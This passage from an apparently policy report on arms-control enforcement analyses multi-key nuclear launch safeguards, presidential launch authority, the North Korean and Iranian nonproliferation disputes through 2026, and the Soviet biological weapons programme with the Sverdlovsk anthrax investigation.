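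Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position follow a "principle of conformity" by discussing the decision with the others, deferring to the group, or demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. This advice assumes that people want to avoid mistakes. It would not restrain an impulsive or malicious key-holder, and it could hold back a lone member who happened to be right. A lock that requires several keys prevents a key-holder from acting alone even if that person is unwilling to defer to the group.

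The same arithmetic applies to bad intentions. Give five people a key each, and suppose that in a given crisis each has an independent 5% chance of wanting to use the weapon wrongly. If one key is enough, the chance that somebody can do so is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

If each of five people independently has a 5% chance of wanting to launch, the chance that exactly one wants to is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 20.4%. Requiring a second key rules out those cases and leaves a 2.3% chance that enough people want to launch. Requiring a third key reduces that chance to 0.12%.

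Now suppose a legitimate order arrives, and each key-holder has a 90% chance of being reachable and willing to carry it out. The table shows both results.

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that wrongful use can go ahead | Chance that rightful use can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

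Requiring three keys out of five looks like the best choice here. It cuts the risk of wrongful use by a factor of almost 200 compared with a single key, while lowering reliability by less than one percentage point. Requiring a fourth key reduces an already small risk further but blocks rightful use about once in twelve times. If all five keys are required, a single absence or refusal can block rightful use. The same choice arises in proposals for shared keys on AI chips.

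All these figures assume that the key-holders make mistakes independently, but people who watch the same radar screen, obey the same general or fear the same mob do not. Suppose that in 4% of crises a false alarm convinces all five that they should fire, and that otherwise each has about a 1% chance of wanting to. Each person's overall chance of wanting to fire wrongly is still 5%, but the chance that three will agree to do so rises from 0.12% to about 4%. Requiring all five to agree barely reduces it.

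Shared failures can also block rightful use. If there is a 5% chance that an attack cuts off every key-holder at once, the success rate for three keys falls from 99.1% to about 94%. Adding key-holders at the same headquarters would not raise it. A coalition therefore gains more from key-holders with separate sources of information, employers and means of communication than from a larger number who share them.

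### The leader whom no second key restrains

Locks also don't stop a person who has authority over the codes. By some accounts, the plotters of the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. The commanders of the nuclear forces reportedly decided to cut the plotters out of the system. That safeguard depended on a few officers refusing to obey the people who had seized power.

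In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may consult advisers, but he does not need their agreement. He picks an attack plan and reads out a code to prove who he is, and military staff then send the order to the crews. Two-person rules further down the chain of command stop a single officer from launching without an order, but they do not require anyone to agree that the president's order is wise.

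Officers must refuse an illegal order, but this is a weak check. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that he would have questioned an order he thought unlawful, but he could not say exactly what would have happened next. A strike from one of the prepared plans would also look lawful to most crews, who would have little information and only minutes to decide.

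In August 1974, shortly after Richard Nixon resigned as president, newspapers reported that Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had watched for irregular orders to the armed forces during Nixon's last days in office. Schlesinger later said he had told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. No written instruction has come to light, and the defence secretary had no legal power to give himself a veto. Nixon issued no such order, so nobody knows whether commanders would have checked first.

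The second attempt came on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summoned the officers who handle launch orders. He told them to do nothing unless he was part of the procedure, and made each of them confirm the instruction.

Milley described the meeting more modestly when he testified to the Senate that September. He said he had gone over the existing procedures with his staff after the Speaker of the House called him about the president's state of mind. He agreed that only the president could order a launch, and placed himself in the chain of communication rather than the chain of command. The meeting itself is well established, but it is still disputed whether Milley was requiring a second approval for a launch or insisting on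 a consultation that the rules already expected.

Such improvised checks are dangerous because an officer who can quietly block a reckless president can also block a sensible one, and voters cannot remove the officer. A law requiring a second consent would at least specify in advance whose consent is needed.

### Requiring a second consent

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their use. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a quicker check, which would require the defence secretary to certify before a first strike that the order was authentic, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Congress has adopted neither proposal, and the president can still order a first strike without anyone's consent.

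The usual objection to both proposals is that the president may not have time to follow them. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. Both proposals would leave the president free to respond to a nuclear attack, which answers much of this objection. But a president who launches on warning, before anything has exploded, may be responding to an attack or to a faulty sensor, so the law would have to specify whether such a launch counts as a response to an attack.

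At the 2017 hearing, Feaver distinguished between the military waking the president because an attack seems to be on its way and the president waking the military because he wants to launch one. Requiring a second person's consent could prevent a rightful response in the first case, but would do little harm in the second, where there is usually time to ask. An impulsive leader is also most dangerous in the second case.

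Opponents also argue that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and that a slower American decision would worry allies who rely on the threat of first use. The argument about allies is stronger if a conventional attack could overwhelm them within days, and weaker if they fear a needless war more than a delay.

Requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch may not add much protection if that person owes their job to the president. Suppose a president has a 5% chance of wanting to use nuclear weapons wrongfully. If the second person is independent and would approve one wrongful order in twenty, the risk falls to 0.25%. If they would approve half of such orders out of loyalty or fear, it falls only to 2.5%. A president who can replace them with somebody more willing may push the risk back up to nearly 5%. Congressional leaders would be harder to replace, though it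 would also be harder to reach them quickly.

### The case for seeming impulsive

Some leaders have thought a reputation for impulsiveness useful. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the leader making it would suffer as much as the victim, but it is more believable if that leader might act without thinking. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in 1978 that Nixon had called this his "madman theory" and hoped it would frighten North Vietnam into making peace.

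The phrase comes from Haldeman's memory, but declassified records show that Nixon acted in a similar spirit. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on a higher state of alert, intending the Soviet Union to notice. Moscow did not press North Vietnam into a settlement, and the war went on for years. In October 2024 Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that China's leader would not blockade Taiwan because he knew Trump was crazy. The absence of a blockade does not prove Trump right, since China may have had other reasons to hold back.

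The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested the idea more systematically in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). She separates leaders who seem to want something to an extreme degree from those who seem unable to weigh consequences, and asks whether the apparent madness concerns one issue or the leader's whole character. Using the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argues that extreme preferences about a single issue help a leader most in bargaining, because an opponent can satisfy him and expect him to stop.

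In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compared them with the outcomes of disputes. A reputation for madness made it harder for leaders to deter challenges in general. In a crisis, it sometimes hurt them too, but could help under certain conditions. The statistics cannot fully isolate the effect of the reputation, because leaders do not acquire their reputations at random and those who seem mad may also pick worse fights. Even so, the results give little support for cultivating such a reputation.

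The strategy can fail if the leader seems too erratic. Suppose an opponent would lose 10 by conceding and 100 in a war. If it expects a 20% chance of war after refusing and none after conceding, its expected loss is 20 from refusing and 10 from conceding, so it concedes. But if the leader seems erratic enough to attack 15% of the time even after getting what he asked for, the expected loss from conceding rises to 10 + 15 = 25, and the opponent does better to refuse.

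Whenever coalition members decide whether to give up a capability in exchange for a leader's promise of restraint, they are in the same position as the opponent. The more convincingly he has shown that he might do anything, the less reason they have to trust his promise.

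## North Korea and Iran in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The coded locks on American bombs in Europe worked because the United States had built the bombs and kept the codes. No country has that kind of control over another country's uranium plants, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on promises, inspections and the threat of penalties. Any member may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran has stayed, and Israel and the United States have bombed its nuclear sites in two wars.

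### A bargain with an exit

The treaty lets five members keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. They must not help other states get nuclear weapons and are supposed to work towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy, as The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* explains. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and most governments assume Israel has them too.

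Civilian and military nuclear work overlap. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4% for a power station can also enrich it to the 90% that a bomb needs, and a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. A patient member can therefore build much of what a weapons programme requires without breaking the treaty's rules.

Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events. The others can use that time to bargain or apply pressure, but they cannot block the withdrawal. Negotiators accepted this because many governments will not sign an agreement they can never leave. Drafters of treaties on AI may have to accept it for the same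 reason.

### How a suspicion reaches the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks whether members keep their commitments under the treaty. Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and plants. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples, and compare the results with the declaration. They mainly visit declared sites, but an optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them access to more places and information.

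If the agency finds discrepancies in a member's declaration, it reports them to its board of 35 governments. Once the board finds a member in breach, the IAEA's statute says the board "shall" report the matter to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the board has considerable freedom over when to report. The Council can then impose sanctions with nine of its 15 votes, provided no permanent member vetoes them. A member with a firm ally among the five permanent members can therefore escape UN penalties even when inspectors have caught it.

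### North Korea: caught, then paid to stay

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring an inspection agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. But samples from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon indicated that it had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, so it could have been hiding much more. One isotope in plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated.

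American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access to both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The board reported the breach to the Security Council in April. China was unwilling to support sanctions, so the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. Talks with the United States achieved more, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was to take effect.

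The crisis returned in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors take the samples they wanted. This destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States considered bombing the site, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

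North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty, freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection, and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an international group led by the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and build two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would have to settle the questions about its past nuclear activities before it received the new reactors' key nuclear parts. The deal rewarded North Korea in stages, as the UN's fund in Mozambique had rewarded RENAMO.

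In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which offered a second route to a bomb. They said its diplomats had admitted this, and North Korea later denied it. The oil deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

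North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. Inspectors returned under another deal in 2007, but North Korea expelled them in 2009 and has not let them back. It had carried out six tests by 2017.

### A member or not?

Governments have never agreed on whether North Korea legally left the treaty. One objection to its withdrawal is that it could not resume a notice it had suspended nearly ten years earlier, and so owed the other members a new three months' notice. Even then, the notice period would have ended in April 2003. A stronger objection is that a state should not be able to escape its obligations by leaving after it has broken them, but Article X does not make compliance a condition of withdrawal.

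The treaty's members have avoided deciding whether North Korea still belongs to it. The usual count of 191 parties includes North Korea, but the chairs of treaty conferences have held its nameplate themselves to avoid a ruling on its seat. Either ruling would be awkward. If North Korea has left, it broke the rules and then withdrew without the others' consent. If it is still a member, the treaty has a sixth member with nuclear weapons, which the treaty's text does not allow.

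In 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea take back its withdrawal from the treaty. In 2009 it affirmed that a state stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving, but neither statement restored inspections.

### Did inducement fail, or did Washington abandon it?

On one reading, North Korea always meant to build the bomb and cheated to gain time, accepting concessions for halting one weapons programme while it started another. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in 2006 that the scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. For years North Korea denied having an enrichment programme, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working plant.

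The other reading starts with the deal's success in keeping the reactor and the reprocessing plant shut for eight years, with inspectors present. But the United States and its partners delivered the oil late and did not pour the first concrete for the promised reactors until August 2002, a few months before the target date for finishing them. Political relations improved slowly, then worsened when President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that Washington repeatedly gave up chances to limit the programme.

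Both accounts can be partly true. The deal stopped the plutonium programme, which inspectors could watch, but did not stop enrichment, which they could not. The decision to stop the oil is easier to judge than North Korea's intentions. In 2002 North Korea's enrichment work was probably years from producing a weapon, whereas the 8,000 stored fuel rods held enough plutonium for several bombs and needed only reprocessing. Ending the whole agreement to punish the enrichment work also removed the limits on this more immediate danger, and North Korea reprocessed the rods once the deal collapsed.

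If the oil shipments had continued, North Korea might still have armed itself by finishing its enrichment plant in secret and leaving the treaty later. But the delay would have given the other members more time, and the inspectors would have remained at Yongbyon in the meantime.

### Iran and sanctions that return by default

Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970 and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, traces what followed. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium, imposed sanctions in December, and tightened them several times up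 to 2010. The United States separately restricted Iran's trade much more than the UN did.

In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also accepted limits on its centrifuges and much closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. In exchange, the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

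Western governments worried that they could not restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, because Russia or China would veto them. The negotiators solved this with a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council. If the Council did not pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
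|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to continue the relief |
| Effect of a single veto | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |

Snapback let one participant punish Iran even if all the others objected, but it gave Iran no equivalent power. If another participant broke its promises, Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own.

### Defection by the strongest member

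The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. President Trump objected that the deal's limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles. Both objections were to the terms, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump had always opposed the deal, and once elected he could leave it without anyone's approval because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified.

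The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal was what this report calls an open defection, and the other participants could do little about it. Britain, France and Germany still supported the deal, but their companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. A European channel set up for trade with Iran completed only one transaction. Threatening to exclude the United States would have been useless because it wanted to leave, and none of the others could penalize it seriously without doing too much harm to themselves.

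Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then broke them in steps. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60% and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Each step put pressure on the Europeans, who were still in the deal, and brought Iran closer to a bomb. This is the danger of punishing in kind discussed earlier under penalties.

The United States lost one form of influence by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. When it tried to use snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, in 2020, nearly all the other members of the Security Council said it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany still were, and they started the procedure in August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief. Six earlier sanctions resolutions therefore applied again from 28 September, according to the IAEA's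 *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

Snapback overcame the veto, as its designers intended. But Iran, Russia and China deny that it was lawful, and sanctions work badly if large trading partners ignore them. Iran had already suffered a far heavier punishment before snapback took effect.

### A finding on Thursday, bombs on Friday

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, and 11 abstained, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

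The finding mostly concerned past activity. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at places that Iran had never declared, and Iran had given no credible explanation. The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), links these places to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also accuses Iran of cleaning up sites and moving material or contaminated equipment that inspectors still cannot find. It expresses concern that Iran was producing highly enriched uranium, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

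The board left the timing of a referral to the Security Council for later and supported a diplomatic solution, including the talks Iran and the United States were then holding. Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The resolution did not authorise either attack. An operation the size of Israel's takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the finding cannot have caused it.

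On the day of the vote, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel when the bombing started, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. In September its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The agency's board passed another resolution criticising Iran on 20 November, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, attributes the cancellation to the resolution. Scholars of the management school would see this as a warning against pressure, but the agreement was already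 producing less than the IAEA had expected, because Iran had not yet supplied the required report on its bombed sites.

### The second war and the referral

Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. On 18 June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they did not reach a final agreement within the 60 days it allowed, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

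The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, after putting off the step three times. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed, as Reuters reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (The Straits Times). The four sponsors, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that they had waited more than a year to give Iran further chances.

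The referral imposed no penalty. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China were likely to block any action. Snapback had also already restored the six older resolutions. Still, support on the board had grown from 19 votes in June 2025 to 23, even though two wars had given Iran a strong claim to be the injured party.

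### Where Iran's membership stands

As of 5 December 2026, Iran is still a member of the treaty and has not given notice of withdrawal under Article X. ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026) reports that Araghchi, an Iranian minister, told a conference in Doha that day that the government was not considering withdrawal. He also said it was legitimate to ask whether Iran should change its nuclear doctrine, since treaty membership had not protected its plants. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and Tehran Times' *Araghchi* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that Iran now has a new leader but that its beliefs have not changed.

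Other officials have left the decision open. In September, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran had not yet decided whether to withdraw and that the decision would depend on American behaviour. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board that month, as Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports. By November parliament had at least nine such bills. The chairman of its security committee said that parliament would pass one quickly once the state's leadership decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The bills therefore serve partly as a threat, and most threats to leave international organisations are never carried out.

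If Iran gave notice of withdrawal now, it would leave the treaty in early March 2027. Its main inspection agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so it would no longer be legally required to admit inspectors. Iran currently accepts that duty in principle but refuses access to the bombed sites. It told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

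### The case for force

Supporters of the strikes can argue that nothing else was going to enforce the treaty. The IAEA had spent years asking about the undeclared sites, and Russia and China stood in the way of new UN sanctions. Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

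The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the agency had been inspecting. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming That Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful*. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the attack by saying that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon "one way or the other", according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

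An earlier case also supports this side. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria, another member of the treaty, was building in secret with North Korean help. There is no public evidence that Syria built another. The strike came before the reactor started up, so Syria had no plutonium from it to hide.

Iran was in a different position because it already had the uranium, and containers of uranium are much easier to move than an enrichment plant. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, but nobody has checked. A lack of repairs at known sites is also weak evidence about unknown ones.

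### What inspectors can no longer see

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports that the agency can no longer state the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, which totalled 9,874.9 kilograms across all enrichment levels just before the first strikes. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched material every month but have not done so for about 18 months. Since the second war began, they have visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

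Not all of this followed from the bombing.

| What inspectors cannot check | Since when | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge workshops and undeclared sites | February 2021 | Iran stopped extra inspections after the US left the 2015 deal |
| The stock of highly enriched uranium | June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes, then Iran's refusal of access |
| The new Isfahan plant | Never inspected | Bombing began on the day of the planned visit |

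The gap from 2021 makes the later ones worse, because the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran made after that date and cannot rule out that some survived in storage. Iran could in principle use them to enrich the missing uranium at a small hidden plant. Satellite pictures have shown vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

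In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blames the attacks for Iran's refusal to give inspectors access. The IAEA answers that a member cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, and Western governments add that no safety problem now keeps inspectors out. Iran does have a real security concern, because an accurate report on surviving material would show its enemies what is left to bomb. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Withdrawal from the NPT Goes Before Iran's Parliament* reports that one Iranian lawmaker said inspectors had become spotters for air strikes. That accusation lacks public proof, but even honest inspectors produce information that an attacker could use.

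### Does staying still bring any safety?

Critics of the strikes on Iran fear that other governments will conclude that nuclear weapons protect them better than staying in the treaty does. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered an attack on its nuclear sites. Iran stayed in the treaty and has suffered two such attacks. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. These comparisons omit that North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China long before it had a bomb, and that NATO intervened in Libya because of a civil war.

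In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was open to IAEA inspection. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme much larger than what had existed before. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when inspectors gained sweeping powers and dismantled what they found. Iraq's case suggests that force works better when it leads to inspections than when it is limited to bombing.

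Signs inside Iran support the critics' warning, but so far they are only talk. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, lists several in an article summarised in Tabnak's *We Must Not Fall into the Trap of Building an Atomic Bomb*. Thirty-two former officials called in September 2026 for immediate withdrawal from the treaty, and a member of parliament publicly demanded nuclear tests. Mousavian wants Iran to stay. He argues that a country that leaves to build a bomb invites attack before the bomb is ready to deter anyone.

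Araghchi's complaint is about the risk of attack inside the treaty, while Mousavian's argument depends on how much higher that risk would be outside it. A member has a reason to stay only if the added risk of leaving outweighs what it would gain by leaving.

Suppose an attack would do a country 100 units of harm, and being free to build a bomb is worth 40 units to it. If the chance of attack is 5% inside the treaty and 60% outside, its expected loss is 5 if it stays and 60 − 40 = 20 if it leaves, so it stays. If strikes on members raise the chance inside to 30%, its expected loss from staying rises to 30 while its expected loss from leaving is still 20, so it leaves. The other members could keep it in by raising the risk outside above 70% or by bringing the risk inside below 20%.

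American threats raise the risk of attack for a country outside the treaty, and the guarantees that Iran demands would lower the risk for a country inside it. Threats may fail against a government that expects an attack whatever it does, and both wars on Iran began while it was negotiating with the United States. But a promise not to attack would also protect a member that was using its membership as cover, unless inspectors returned first or at the same time. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors back in, which would allow each side to test the other before giving up much.

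Iran's allies also affect its decision about whether to build a bomb. Araghchi said in November that Russia and China oppose a change in Iran's nuclear doctrine, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). Building a bomb would therefore disappoint the two governments that shield Iran from new UN penalties, and Iran has few other powerful partners.

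## Soviet biological weapons and Syrian chemical weapons

Iran's allies can block new UN penalties against it, but inspectors had at least measured its uranium and reported what they found. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly violated it until the Soviet state ended. Syria's government violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors caught it, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights.

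### A weapons programme disguised as a drug company

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969.

The Soviet army already had germ-weapons laboratories in Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the country's leaders that new methods in genetics had military uses. Soon after signing the treaty, they set up a second organisation, Biopreparat. It looked like a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, and did make some, but it also did secret work for the Ministry of Defence. Other ministries worked on diseases of crops and livestock, and the army had a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Officials gave employees different cover stories depending on how much each needed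 to know.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, estimated in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them at Biopreparat. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas confirm the outline of his account but treat some of his more dramatic claims with caution.

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that the United States may have encouraged this belief, because the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Without inspections, neither side had a reliable way to correct such a mistake.

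Whatever its motive, the Soviet Union behaved like a patient member that had calculated it would gain by cheating. With the payoffs used at the start of this report, a member with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 does better by cheating if it expects to go undiscovered for 14 years. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years when one of its directors first told a Western government about its work.

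### How researchers traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, and Moscow again blamed infected meat.

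Outsiders could not easily disprove the Soviet claim that the anthrax came from meat, because people can catch it that way and the disease was present in local livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on the case, found the claim plausible when doctors from Moscow presented it in 1988. He went to check it after the Soviet Union broke up.

Meselson and six colleagues published the results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They worked out what had happened in four steps.

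1. They identified victims from official lists, gravestones and interviews with families, and counted at least 66 deaths.
2. They mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory to the edge of the city.
3. They found that livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.
4. They compared the line with weather records. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before people fell ill.

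People fell ill in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, whereas bad meat would have made them ill wherever they bought or ate it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the disease.

The method required little more than a map, a list of names and permission to ask questions. The findings were not published until fifteen years after the accident because the Soviet government had refused that permission.

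### An admission, and laboratories that stayed closed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The American and British ambassadors confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in May 1990, but they did so privately because their governments were negotiating with him over Germany and arms cuts and did not want to weaken him. Iklé had predicted this kind of hesitation.

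American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts gave evasive answers and kept them out of some areas. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied a much fuller account.

By then Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was president of Russia. In April 1992 he ordered an end to all work that broke the treaty, and in May he told a newspaper that military research had caused the outbreak. He put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the old chemical weapons programme, in charge of the office meant to oversee the dismantling. In 1995 the United States imposed sanctions on Kuntsevich for allegedly helping Syria develop chemical weapons.

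In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. American and British teams went to several civilian sites in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the other two countries, including some owned by a drug company. The three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the talks stalled in the mid-1990s. No foreign inspectors have seen inside the three main Russian military laboratories. The US State Department has assessed since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

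### Why the treaty could not respond

A member that suspects another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can ask for consultations. If consultations fail, it can complain to the UN Security Council, which may start an investigation. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto an investigation, and no government ever lodged a complaint against it there.

Detection deters cheating only if a response is likely to follow. The Soviet Union faced almost no chance of a response through the treaty's own procedure, so better intelligence about its programme could not have made that procedure a deterrent. Such intelligence could only help governments acting outside the treaty, as Britain and the United States did in 1990.

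In October 2022, Russia made the first formal complaint. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

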